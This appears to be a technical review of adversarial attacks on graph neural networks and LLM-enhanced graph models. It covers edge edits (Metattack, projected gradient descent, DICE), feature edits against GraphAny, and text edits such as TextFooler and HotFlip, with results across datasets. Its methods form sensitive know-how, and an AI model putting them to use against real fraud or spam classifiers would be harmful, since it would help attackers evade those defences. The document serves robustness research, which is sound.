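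Retraining for every edit takes a lot of computation. Lei and colleagues trained for 100 steps each time, so editing 20% of Cora's edges takes 1,086 edits and about 109,000 training steps, and the attacker must also differentiate through every step. The gradient also needs a lot of memory because it has an entry for every pair of nodes. In ordinary precision, it takes about 1.6 gigabytes for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, and 115 gigabytes for ArXiv, which has 169,343. The processor that Lei and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes. They found Metattack usable only on graphs up to about the size of PubMed.

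A gradient is also only a local estimate. If the new link in the opening example has a strength $w$ between 0 and 1, the average is $(3-2w)/(3+w)$. The slope at $w=0$ is −1, so the gradient predicts that a full link would lower the average to 0, but the true value is 0.25. For the node with nine neighbours, the predicted value is 0.70 and the true value is 0.73. The estimate is least accurate for nodes with few links, which are the ones an attacker most wants to target.

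### Fractional edges and random blocks

Projected gradient descent, which Xu and colleagues applied to edges in 2019, changes all the pairs at once. Each pair of nodes $i$ gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 that says how far its link has been flipped. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{s}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(A+C\circ S\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le s_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i s_i\le\Delta,$$

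where $S$ arranges the fractions as a matrix, $C$ is +1 for missing links and −1 for existing ones, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\Delta$ is the budget. Each round has two parts. The attacker moves $s$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects it back onto the permitted set. If the fractions add up to more than the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount from all of them and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

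Suppose the budget is one edit and a gradient step has given three candidate edits the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These sum to 1.8, so the projection subtracts 0.267 from each to bring the total down to 1, leaving about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. After the last round, the attacker draws random sets of edits, using each edit's value as its probability of being included, then discards any sets that exceed the budget and keeps the most harmful of the rest. Lei and colleagues used 200 gradient steps and 20 draws.

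This attack takes far less computation than Metattack because the number of steps does not grow with the number of edits. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, which suits an evasion attack, though a poisoning variant alternates between editing the graph and retraining the surrogate. Because the fractions change gradually, the attacker can recompute the slope as they change instead of relying on its value at zero. However, the final graph can contain only whole edges, and the sampled graph can be less harmful than the fractional one.

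Memory is still a problem, since ArXiv has 14.3 billion node pairs. Geisler and colleagues (2021) used block coordinate descent, which works on a random block of pairs at a time. In one version, the attacker runs the projected steps within the block, keeps the pairs with positive fractions and replaces the others with new random ones. In the greedy version, the attacker computes gradients for the block and flips the best pairs outright. Lei and colleagues used the greedy version on their larger graphs, with blocks of a million pairs, so the memory needed hardly depends on the size of the graph. A million is about 0.007% of ArXiv's pairs. A uniformly drawn block of that size would contain only about 80 existing links, so nearly every possible edit is an addition.

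Geisler and colleagues also found that an attacker who maximises the usual classification loss can waste much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. In the opening example, two hostile links have already flipped the node. A third would push its average from −0.2 to −0.5, which raises the loss but does not reduce accuracy further. One remedy is to maximise the average of $\tanh(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y)$, where the $z$ are a node's class scores. This function flattens out once a node is clearly misclassified, so the gradient points towards nodes still close to the boundary.

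### Cutting same-class links and adding cross-class ones

DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") needs no gradients. It removes random links between nodes of the same class and adds random links between nodes of different classes. On Cora, 40% of the edge count is about 2,170 edits. If half are deletions and half additions, homophily falls from 0.81 to 0.61.

The gradient attacks end up doing something similar. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of linked nodes before and after attacks and found that the edits reverse the graph's usual pattern. The attacks add links between dissimilar nodes in homophilous graphs, where similar nodes tend to link, and between similar nodes in graphs where dissimilar ones tend to link. DICE does only the first, so it suits homophilous graphs. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*,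 Metattack lowered the average similarity between linked PubMed papers from 0.40 to 0.36, a shift that a defender could look for.

DICE is weak because it does not consider which nodes are worth attacking. On a graph like Cora, it also differs little from random editing. Cora has seven subjects, so more than four in five random pairs of papers are on different subjects, and four in five existing links join papers on the same subject. Most random edits therefore already follow DICE's rule of adding links between subjects and deleting links within them.

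HeuristicAttack, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, favours edges that involve training nodes. It selects nodes with a probability inversely proportional to their number of links, so it picks a paper with one citation link ten times as often as a paper with ten. Lei and colleagues tried several mixtures of additions and deletions and found that an even split was the most stable. Like DICE, HeuristicAttack requires the nodes' classes, and an attacker who knows only some of them has to guess the rest.

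| Attack | Aim | How the attacker chooses edits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | One node | One at a time, by their effect on a linear surrogate | One score for every possible neighbour at each step |
| Metattack | Many nodes, by poisoning | One at a time, by a gradient through training | A training run per edit and tables with an entry for every pair |
| Projected gradient descent | Many nodes | All together, as fractions | Tables with an entry for every pair |
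| Greedy block coordinate descent | Many nodes | In batches from random blocks of pairs | Memory set by the block size; many pairs never examined |
| DICE | Many nodes | At random, by class | Knowledge of the classes |
| HeuristicAttack | Many nodes, by poisoning | At random, by class, link count and role in training | Knowledge of the classes |

HeuristicAttack, a simple rule, did more damage than the more sophisticated Metattack on Cora in the comparison described earlier, with and without a validation set. It also scales better, although Lei and colleagues left out Computer and ArXiv when they ran it because those graphs were too large.

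### Why WikiCS collapses and PubMed barely moves

In the ten-dataset test described earlier, Lei and colleagues chose which edges to edit using projected gradient descent on the smaller graphs and greedy block coordinate descent on the larger ones. Editing 20% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy from 81.9% to 20.4% on WikiCS, but only from 86.8% to 80.1% on PubMed.

They suggest that datasets differ in how much a model needs the neighbours. When they fine-tuned a language model with and without the neighbours' text, including it raised accuracy by 0.1 points on PubMed and 12.6 on Computer. Consistent with this, the GraphLLMs and the more resistant graph neural networks lost most on datasets like Computer, where neighbours help more. But the explanation does not fit the plain GCN, as the table shows. The average number of links in the table is calculated from the dataset sizes that Lei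 and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Links per node | Gain from neighbours, language model (points) | Relative loss, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 2.7 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Cora | 4.0 | 5.3 | 23% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Reddit | 11.9 | 4.0 | 16% |
| ArXiv | 13.8 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Computer | 16.5 | 12.6 | 59% |
| History | 17.3 | 0.3 | 49% |
| Photo | 20.7 | 6.7 | 54% |
| Instagram | 25.4 | 0.0 | 89% |
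| WikiCS | 36.9 | 0.5 | 75% |

Neighbours barely help the language model on WikiCS, Instagram and History, but the GCN loses between half and nine tenths of its accuracy on these datasets. This is probably because a language model can ignore unhelpful neighbours, while a GCN adds them all up. A node's own features are one of about 38 items in the first layer's sum on WikiCS, compared with one of five or six on PubMed.

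The GCN's loss follows the number of links much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78 over the ten datasets. This seems odd at first, because the budget is a share of the edges and so grows with them. On every dataset except ArXiv, the test set is a fifth of the nodes, so the budget allows one edit for every two links of an average test node. That is about 2 edits per test node on Cora, where the average node has about four neighbours, and 18 on WikiCS, where it has about 37. By the rule from the opening example, a node with four neighbours needs three hostile links and a node with 37 needs twenty, so neither budget is quite enough for the average node.

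But few nodes have exactly the average number of links. The attacker's budget depends on the graph's mean number of links, while the edits needed to attack a node depend on how many links that node has. A WikiCS article with ten links takes only six edits, so the attacker can use the rest on better-connected articles. A GCN also gives more weight to neighbours with few links. If every node has 37 links, each neighbour has a weight of 1/38, or 0.026, in the sum. A newly linked neighbour that previously had two links has a weight of $1/\sqrt{39\times4}$, or 0.080, about three times as much.

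PubMed also seems to be protected by its narrow subject. All of its papers are about diabetes, and it loses less accuracy than Cora and CiteSeer with a similar number of links. Lei and colleagues found that the similarity between its papers clusters around 0.6 whether or not they share a class, so a false neighbour from another class looks much like a true one. In the opening example, such a neighbour would be more like a −0.5 than a −2. They measured similarity with language-model features, so the finding may not carry over exactly to word counts.

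Ten datasets are too few to be conclusive, and the number of links is certainly not the only cause. Switching to RoBERTa features cut the GCN's loss from 89% to 9% on Instagram, but only from 75% to 63% on WikiCS.

The accuracy loss also depends on the architecture. The next table gives relative losses for four ordinary graph neural networks with word-count features. GAT learns a weight for each neighbour. APPNP first predicts from each node's own features, then repeatedly spreads the predictions along the edges, mixing each node's original prediction back in at every step.

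| Model | Cora | PubMed | Computer | Instagram | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23% | 8% | 59% | 89% | 75% |
| GAT | 22% | 8% | 50% | 30% | 52% |
| APPNP | 20% | 4% | 53% | 12% | 29% |
| GPRGNN | 14% | 6% | 40% | 5% | 29% |

APPNP's mixing and GPRGNN's learned weights for each distance let both models keep a node's own evidence, which should help when its neighbours are false. But the comparison favours every model except the GCN, because Lei and colleagues designed the edits on a GCN and only transferred them to the others. On Instagram, the GCN's accuracy falls far below chance while GPRGNN's barely changes, which suggests the edits were fitted to the GCN. An attacker who designed edits against GPRGNN would presumably lower its accuracy by more than 5%.

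The first half of the edit budget does most of the damage. Lei and colleagues repeated the test with half the budget on a GCN with RoBERTa features. On Cora, a budget of 10% of the edges lowered accuracy by 10.5 points, and doubling it lowered accuracy by another 3.9. On WikiCS, the drops were 39.3 and 14.0 points. On eight of the ten datasets, the smaller budget did between 70% and 82% of the larger one's damage, as one would expect if the nodes that need the fewest edits are misclassified first. On the other two, Instagram and Reddit, the GCN was slightly more accurate under the larger budget than under the smaller one. The attacks had been designed for word-count features, and on these two datasets the extra edits apparently didn't help against a model that used other features.

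### When the attacker guesses the wrong text encoder

An attacker who has the texts and the edges may still not know which text encoder the victim uses. Lei and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker's surrogate and the victim different encoders: word counts, RoBERTa, or MiniLM, a smaller language model. For a GCN on Cora with 20% of the edges edited, the relative losses were:

| Attacker's encoder | Victim uses word counts | Victim uses MiniLM | Victim uses RoBERTa |
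|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| MiniLM | 18% | 27% | 22% |
| RoBERTa | 17% | 18% | 21% |

An attack is usually weaker when the attacker's surrogate model encodes text differently from the victim. Against a victim with MiniLM, a surrogate with word counts achieved 16%, while a matching one achieved 27%. For the GCN, the matching surrogate did the most damage in eight of twelve combinations of dataset and victim encoder, so Lei and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the attack is strongest when the encoders match. On CiteSeer, for example, a victim with RoBERTa features kept 63.6% accuracy against a RoBERTa surrogate but only 54.2% against a MiniLM one. MiniLM may be a good encoder to attack with on the citation graphs.

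Edge attacks hold up far better under this mismatch than the word substitutions mentioned earlier, which lowered the accuracy of a GCN with another encoder by less than one point on Cora. On WikiCS, the least effective of the nine encoder pairings still removed 59% of the GCN's accuracy. This is probably because a link between an article on operating systems and one on computational linguistics joins unlike nodes under any sensible encoder. A different encoder changes which of the many bad links is the worst, but they all remain harmful. Keeping the encoder secret therefore hinders the attacker only slightly. Even so, losses reported for only one pairing of encoders may be off by ten points in either direction.

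### Losses when the model trains on the edited graph

The poisoning experiments in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* compare older text features with language-model features on Cora, PubMed and samples from two other datasets. The samples were used to limit the computing resources the attacks needed. One contains 12,011 products from Ogbn-products, an Amazon network of items bought together. The other contains 13,167 computer science papers from Tape-arxiv23, all from 2023 or later. GPT-3.5, which helps to produce some of the language-model features, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so its training data cannot include those papers.

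The older features are word counts or weighted word counts on the first three datasets. On Tape-arxiv23 they come from Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The language-model features come from eight encoders. In two, GPT-3.5 writes explanations or key phrases for a text before a smaller model encodes the result. The other six encode the text directly.

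For Nettack, the experimenters selected test nodes with more than ten links, allowed five edits around each and measured accuracy on those nodes alone. For Metattack, they edited 20% of all edges and measured accuracy on the whole test set. The table gives relative accuracy losses for a GCN. The language-model columns show the mean over the eight encoders, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

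| Dataset | Nettack, older features | Nettack, language models | Metattack, older features | Metattack, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.0% | 26.4% (20.6–31.9) | 7.9% | 5.8% (4.5–8.5) |
| PubMed | 20.7% | 10.5% (6.2–12.8) | 14.0% | 12.0% (7.5–16.9) |
| Ogbn-products | 11.3% | 5.7% (3.3–9.2) | 3.3% | 2.1% (1.8–2.3) |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 17.7% | 13.9% (9.9–18.3) | 11.6% | 7.3% (4.2–9.8) |

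Language-model features reduce the average loss in all eight comparisons, but the choice of encoder matters about as much as the choice between word counts and language-model features. On Cora under Nettack, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large lost 31.9%, about the same as word counts. On PubMed under Metattack, vectors from LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, lost 16.9%, while weighted word counts lost 14.0%.

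The Nettack losses are larger, but they aren't directly comparable because all the edits are made around the nodes on which accuracy is measured. If anything, they understate the loss for a typical node, because the targets have more than ten links and the opening example implies that the classification of such nodes should be among the hardest to change. On Cora, five edits around each target still removed a third of the GCN's accuracy on these nodes.

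The advantage of language models is less certain on Tape-arxiv23, the newest dataset. With GAT in place of the GCN, six of the eight language-model encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy to Nettack than the Word2Vec features did. The mean loss was 22.7% for the encoders and 19.4% for Word2Vec under Nettack, and 10.5% and 9.1% under Metattack. Most of the language-model versions were still more accurate after the attacks because they started higher.

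To test the earlier concern that language models had seen the answers in pretraining, researchers fine-tuned E5-Large, one of the stronger encoders, varying the share of fine-tuning data that came from the test set from 0% to 100%. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but left the relative loss of accuracy about the same. This eases the concern for E5-Large but does not explain why the other encoders lost their lead on Tape-arxiv23.

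GraphSAGE, the third network in these experiments, lost less accuracy than the GCN in most cases. It keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours, so false neighbours cannot dilute it. With the older features on PubMed, Nettack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy by 7.0%, compared with 20.7% for the GCN.

These figures also depend on how strong the attack is. SGA is similar to Nettack but needs less computation, because it computes gradients only in a small part of the graph around the target. With the same five edits and the older features, it was slightly weaker than Nettack against the GCN on three datasets. On Tape-arxiv23, however, it removed 63.9% of the GCN's accuracy while Nettack removed 17.7%, so testing only with Nettack would have made that GCN look much safer than it was. Language-model features gave little protection against SGA there, with losses between 43%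 and 68%.

Metattack also looks beatable. For the GCN with older features, DICE with a budget of 40% of the edges caused accuracy losses of 15.3% on Cora, 13.8% on PubMed, 16.0% on Ogbn-products and 13.2% on Tape-arxiv23. The comparison isn't fair because DICE had twice Metattack's budget, but on Ogbn-products it caused almost five times the loss without using Metattack's optimization.

Metattack, a poisoning attack, removed 7.9% of a GCN's accuracy on Cora, while the evasion attack of Lei and colleagues removed 23%. Both experiments used word counts as node features and allowed 1,086 edits, equal to 20% of the edges. Part of the gap comes from the size of the test set. Lei and colleagues tested evasion on a fifth of the papers, which allowed two edits per test paper. The poisoning experiments tested on four fifths, which allowed half an edit per test paper. A poisoned model can also adapt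 during training, for instance by relying less on misleading links.

Poisoning attacks can fail even with a large budget. Lei and colleagues ran HeuristicAttack with a budget of 30% of the edges, though several captions in their results give 20%. The GCN with word counts lost 22% of its accuracy on Cora and 20% on History, but no measurable accuracy on CiteSeer or WikiCS. On WikiCS, its accuracy went from 80.01% to 79.96%, whereas the evasion attack had removed three quarters of its accuracy on the same graph. HeuristicAttack concentrates its edits around training nodes, which leaves most of a test article's links genuine. This cannot be the only reason the attack failed on WikiCS, because it is equally true on Cora.

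## What happens when node features are edited directly?

Edge attacks change which vectors a model adds up. A feature attack leaves the links alone and changes the vectors themselves, which makes the attacker's search easier. In Nettack's surrogate, the class scores are $\hat A^2XW$, so every entry of $X$ contributes to a target's scores separately. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, use this to score an edit to word $i$ of node $u$:

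$$\Upsilon_{ui}=[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{iy}\big).$$

$v$ is the target, $y$ is its correct class and $c$ is the strongest wrong class. The first factor is the weight of node $u$'s features in the target's sum, and the second is how much more the word favours $c$ than $y$. Adding an absent word helps the attacker if $\Upsilon_{ui}$ is positive, and removing a present word helps if it is negative. The attacker flips the permitted entry with the largest absolute score and repeats. This gradient is exact as long as $c$ remains the strongest wrong class, whereas the gradient for edges was only a local estimate.

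The attacker does not need access to the target's features. In a network without short loops where every node has three neighbours, the target's features have a weight of 1/4 in the target's sum, each neighbour's features have 1/8, and the features of each node two links away have 1/16. A word added to a neighbour therefore does half as much damage as the same word added to the target. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks several accounts and edits them to change the prediction for another account.

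### Nettack's word co-occurrence test

The most harmful words can look out of place. Without restrictions, the words that Nettack favoured for neural-network papers included "david", "efforts" and "accomplished". Zügner and colleagues therefore let the attacker remove any word but add only words that fit the ones already there. They imagine a walker who picks one of the node's words at random, then moves to a random word that has occurred with it somewhere in the data. A new word $i$ passes if the walker is likely enough to land on it:

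$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}>\sigma.$$

$S_u$ is the set of words in node $u$, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have occurred with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the value for a word that has occurred with everything in $S_u$.

Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", "inference" and "method", which have occurred with 10, 20 and 1,000 other words. They contribute 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001 to the sum, so sharing a common word counts for very little. A new word passes if its total is more than half of 0.151, or about 0.076. A word that has occurred only with "bayesian" gets 0.1 and passes, while a word that has occurred with both of the others but not with "bayesian" gets 0.051 and fails.

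With the test in place, the favoured words for neural-network papers became "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". These are less conspicuous, but they also belong to another subject in the data, probabilistic methods, so a classifier that changes its answer may be responding to real evidence. The test also checks only pairs of words, so a list can pass even if no one could write a sensible abstract with it. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses Nettack and this test.

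### Gradient steps under two kinds of limit

If features can take any value, the attacker can change all of them together with projected gradient steps like those described for edges. With $\delta$ as the table of changes and $\Pi$ as the projection back within the budget, each step is

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(X+\delta)\big).$$

One common budget limits how far any entry may move. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, write it as $\|X'-X\|_\infty\le\Delta_X$. With a limit of $\epsilon$, the projection cuts off whatever exceeds it:

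$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_{ui}=\max\big(-\epsilon,\ \min(\epsilon,\ \delta_{ui})\big).$$

The other budget limits how many entries of each node may change. With a limit of $k$, the projection keeps the $k$ largest changes and cancels the rest:

$$\Pi_0(\delta)_{ui}=\begin{cases}\delta_{ui} & \text{if } |\delta_{ui}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in row } u,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

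If an attack step changes four feature entries by 0.30, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.02, a limit of 0.1 per entry reduces the changes to 0.10, −0.10, 0.04 and −0.02. If only one entry may change, the largest change is kept and the result is 0.30, 0, 0 and 0.

Under either limit, a chosen edit changes a class score far more than a random edit of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ entries with weights $w_i$. An attacker who may move each entry by $\epsilon$ can choose the signs so that every move shifts the score in the same direction, for a total change of $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With random signs, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all the weights are equal in size, the chosen edit is $\sqrt d$ times as effective, or about 38 times for Cora's 1,433 entries. Averaging over neighbours widens the gap, because random edits to different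 nodes partly cancel while coordinated ones add up. Under a limit on the number of entries changed, the attacker also gains by picking those with the largest weights.

### How GraphAny classifies a new graph

Kumar and Mishra used both limits to attack GraphAny, a foundation model that reads numeric features without a text encoder. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, designed it to work with any number of features and classes by fitting a new linear classifier to every graph. Let $F$ be the feature table, possibly after averaging over neighbours, $F_L$ its rows for the labelled nodes, and $Y_L$ a table with a 1 for each labelled node's class. The weights that minimise the squared error on the labelled nodes have an exact formula:

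$$W^*=\arg\min_W\|F_LW-Y_L\|^2=F_L^{+}Y_L,\qquad \hat Y=F\,F_L^{+}\,Y_L.$$

$F_L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for tables of any shape. The classifier therefore needs no gradual training.

In a small example, one labelled node of class A has features (2, 0) and one of class B has features (0, 1). The formula gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 for class A and the second a weight of 1 for class B. A test node with features (1, 0.4) scores 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Raising its second feature by 0.15 lifts the score for B to 0.55 and changes the prediction from A to B. The second feature has twice the weight because its values in the labelled data are smaller. In general, the formula can give large weights to patterns that barely vary among the labelled nodes, because it fits the labels as closely as possible even when that requires large weights.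 This may contribute to GraphAny's fragility, since on Cora only 140 labelled papers determine the weights for 1,433 features.

GraphAny defines five such classifiers, with

$$F\in\{X,\ \bar AX,\ \bar A^2X,\ (I-\bar A)X,\ (I-\bar A)^2X\},$$

where multiplying by $\bar A$ averages over a node's neighbours. The first classifier uses a node's own features, the next two use averages over its surroundings, and the last two use differences between the node and its surroundings. For each node $u$, GraphAny combines the predictions into a weighted average, $\bar y_u=\sum_i\alpha_u^{(i)}\hat y_u^{(i)}$.

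A small neural network chooses the weights $\alpha$ from the 20 ordered distances between the five predictions. Shuffling the features or classes leaves those distances unchanged, and a rescaling step reduces the effect of the number of classes, so the network can be used on new graphs. Zhao and colleagues trained this network, the only pretrained part of GraphAny, on Wisconsin, a graph with 120 labelled nodes. GraphAny then averaged 67.3% accuracy over 31 graphs, compared with 66.6% for GCNs trained separately on each graph. The network put most of its weight on the first three classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues switched off the other two during training.

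A feature attack can exploit this design in several ways. Editing an unlabelled node changes its own row of $F$ and those of its neighbours. Editing a labelled node also changes $W^*$, even though the pretrained network stays fixed, which blurs the usual distinction between evasion and poisoning. The weighted average offers little protection, because a wrong class that scores highest in every classifier also scores highest in any positively weighted average of them. In one of Kumar and Mishra's tests, the effect through the distances reached only 17 of 1,000 nodes, so the attack works almost entirely by shifting the linear predictions.

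### Losses on nine graphs

Kumar and Mishra ran 60 gradient steps with full access to the model. They tried limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the change to each entry, and limits of 5, 10, 25 and 50 on the number of entries edited per node. One step in GraphAny has no usable gradient, so they designed the edits on a differentiable copy and measured the drop in accuracy on the real model. The clean accuracies below are Zhao and colleagues' figures for the version pretrained on ArXiv.

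| Dataset | Links per node | Feature entries | Clean (%) | Peak loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3.0 | 1,703 | 73.0 | 39–43% |
| Wisconsin | 3.6 | 1,703 | 65.1 | 55–64% |
| Amazon-Photo | 31.1 | 745 | 90.6 | 61% |
| Amazon-Computers | 35.8 | 767 | 83.0 | 68–69% |
| Cornell | 3.0 | 1,703 | 65.9 | 71% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 1,433 | 79.4 | 87% |
| CiteSeer | 2.7 | 3,703 | 68.3 | 92% |
| WikiCS | 36.9 | 300 | 75.0 | 91–98% |
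| PubMed | 4.5 | 500 | 76.4 | 98% |

Four of the datasets have ranges because Kumar and Mishra give two different peaks for each. The lower peaks probably come from attacks under the per-entry limit alone, since the two lists disagree only where attacks under the limit on the number of entries did the most damage. On Texas, the gap of four percentage points in relative loss is about one node, because the test set has 37 nodes and GraphAny gets about 27 of them right.

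On PubMed, a 98% loss means that accuracy fell from about 76% to below 2%, so the attack made the model misclassify almost every paper. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

The attack caused the 52% loss on Cora mentioned earlier under the smallest limit, five entries per node, and it changed about four of them. Random edits caused a loss of 2% to 5%. With a limit of 25 entries, the attack matched the 87% loss from the per-entry attack.

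Changing four of the 1,433 word entries is a substantial edit to a Cora paper, because a typical paper contains fewer than 20 of those words. The four-entry limit also applies to each node separately, so an attack that edits every paper can make about 10,800 edits, far more than someone who controls a single paper or account could make.

The size of the change matters more on PubMed and WikiCS, where Kumar and Mishra found that random noise also lowered accuracy somewhat. PubMed's features are weighted word counts, mostly small fractions, so moving every entry by 0.2 probably outweighs the original values.

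Random edits to node features can greatly reduce accuracy if they are large enough. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) added random noise to Cora's node features. A GCN's accuracy was 68.4% at one noise level and 41.7% at twice that level, compared with 54.1% under a gradient attack with a different budget. Zhao and colleagues' GCN scored 81.4% on clean Cora. On ArXiv, Abbahaddou and colleagues' GCN had an accuracy between 66% and 69% under all three attacks, so feature edits do not always make a plain GCN lose much accuracy.

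### Could a document produce these vectors?

Kumar and Mishra call the attack on GraphAny realizable because the model accepts the edited feature vectors. Whether an attacker could submit those vectors depends on what their entries represent.

On Cora, the per-entry attack produces fractional word entries and even negative ones, which no document can contain. The sparse attack is more realistic, since an author could add or remove four words. But it limits only how many entries change and does not require the new values to be 0 or 1.

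Weighted word counts can be fractions but not negative, and they depend on one another, so an attacker cannot set 500 of them independently. If the weights reflect how often each word appears relative to the length of the text, adding one word lowers the values for the rest.

A text encoder makes the problem harder still, because texts of a given length produce only finitely many vectors, and a gradient step will almost always land between them. The attacker then has to find a text whose vector is close enough to do the same damage. Fan and colleagues criticise existing graph attacks for missing weaknesses that arise in the raw text.

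Kumar and Mishra acknowledge that, for their feature attack, they assume the attacker controls the attributes and do not limit how noticeable the edits are. They therefore describe the losses as upper bounds on the attacker's power.

The assumption is more plausible when the features are numbers that people set themselves. A seller chooses a product's price, and the owner of a fake account decides how often it posts and how many accounts it follows. Zügner and colleagues cite spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate product websites as examples of such attackers. Even these attackers cannot set every feature, since an account's age, for example, depends on when they opened it.

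However, the features in all nine of Kumar and Mishra's graphs come from the text of papers, web pages, Wikipedia articles or product reviews. Tolokers, another of the 31 graphs on which Zhao and colleagues tested GraphAny, would be a better test. Its nodes are crowd workers, each described by ten features from their profile and task record, and the model predicts which workers were banned. A worker who wants to avoid a ban could change some of those features.

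### A bound on the damage from feature edits

Experiments measure only the attacks that someone has tried. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore derive a limit for a GCN under any feature attack. They define expected vulnerability as the probability that an edit within a budget $\epsilon$ moves the model's output by more than $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]=\Pr\big[\,\|f(A,\tilde X)-f(A,X)\|>\sigma\,\big].$$

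The graph comes from the data, and $\tilde X$ is a random feature table within distance $\epsilon$ of $X$. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, restates the definition in a doctoral thesis. For a GCN with $L$ layers, the 2024 paper proves that

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon\,\hat w_G}{\sigma}\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W^{(l)}\|_\infty.$$

Each norm $\|W^{(l)}\|_\infty$ limits how much layer $l$ can enlarge a change. The factor $\hat w_G$ reflects how the graph spreads the change. It is the largest value, over all nodes, of the summed normalised weights of all walks of length $L-1$ that start at the node. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\hat w_G$ is 1, two layers with norms of 2 give a bound of 0.4. With norms of 5 the bound is 2.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound also concerns how far the output moves, which can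 be large without changing the predicted class.

An average over random edits can hide a damaging edit, as GraphAny's random controls show. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that their result also covers the worst case. This argument is reasonable for the bound, because the norms limit the effect of every edit within the budget. The argument does not hold for their experimental estimates of vulnerability, which come from randomly sampled edits and so resemble a random control.

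They also conclude that feature attacks should do more harm in dense graphs, because an edit can reach a node by more routes. But a GCN gives each route less weight when nodes have more links. If every node has the same number of links, the weights of the routes from each node add up to exactly 1, however many links there are. The total can grow when some nodes have far more links than others, so uneven graphs may be more exposed than dense ones. GraphAny is not a GCN, but its losses do not rise with density either. It lost 92% on CiteSeer, which has 2.7 links per node, and 61% on Amazon-Photo, which has 31.

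## How is text edited, and does the damage carry over to other models?

When an attacker edits text directly, every candidate edit is already a text that someone could submit, so the attacker doesn't have to find a document that matches a harmful vector. But the search is harder because the attacker has to propose whole edits, run them through the text encoder and the graph model, and keep the ones that do harm.

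An edit also has to change the node's vector enough to matter once a GCN has added the neighbours' vectors to it.

### From typos to paraphrases

The smallest edits change single characters. DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues published in 2018, scores each word by how much it affects the model's answer, then inserts, deletes, replaces or transposes characters in the highest-scoring words. A person still understands "nueral network", but a word-count encoder has no entry for "nueral", so the typo has the same effect as deleting the word. A language model splits the unfamiliar word into fragments and computes its vector from those and the surrounding text.

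TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, replaces whole words. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each class:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls.
2. Start with the word that causes the largest fall, and list its near-synonyms.
3. Discard synonyms that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the text too much, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.
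4. If any remaining synonym changes the model's answer, use the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise, use the one that lowers the probability most and move on to the next word.

Suppose a model gives an abstract a 0.90 probability of being about neural networks. If deleting "neural" lowers this to 0.55 and deleting "propose" lowers it to 0.89, the attacker edits "neural" first.

BERT-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, ranks words in a similar way but takes its replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. The replacements fit the surrounding words but may change the meaning. For example, "unlabelled" could replace "labelled" in "we train the network on labelled data", which would give the sentence the opposite meaning.

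MAYA, which Chen, Su and Wei published in 2021, paraphrases whole sentences or phrases as well as replacing single words. At each step it keeps the version that most increases the model's error. Like the other attacks, it is meant to preserve the meaning so that the original class remains correct.

### A word swap guided by gradients

TextFooler and BERT-Attack have to query the model for each candidate. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient. This is the idea behind HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. A language model first turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector. Let $e_a$ be the vector of the current token, $e_b$ that of a replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the vector at that position. The estimated change in the loss is

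$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot g.$$

Kumar and Mishra use this estimate to attack ZeroG and OFA, another foundation model that compares each node's vector with the vectors of short class descriptions. They leave the nodes alone and edit the descriptions, searching over all the classes together:

1. Split each description into tokens and compute the gradient of the test nodes' classification loss with respect to every token's vector.
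2. Use the formula to score every swap of a token for another in the vocabulary.
3. Insert the best-scoring candidates into the description and encode each version with the real text encoder.
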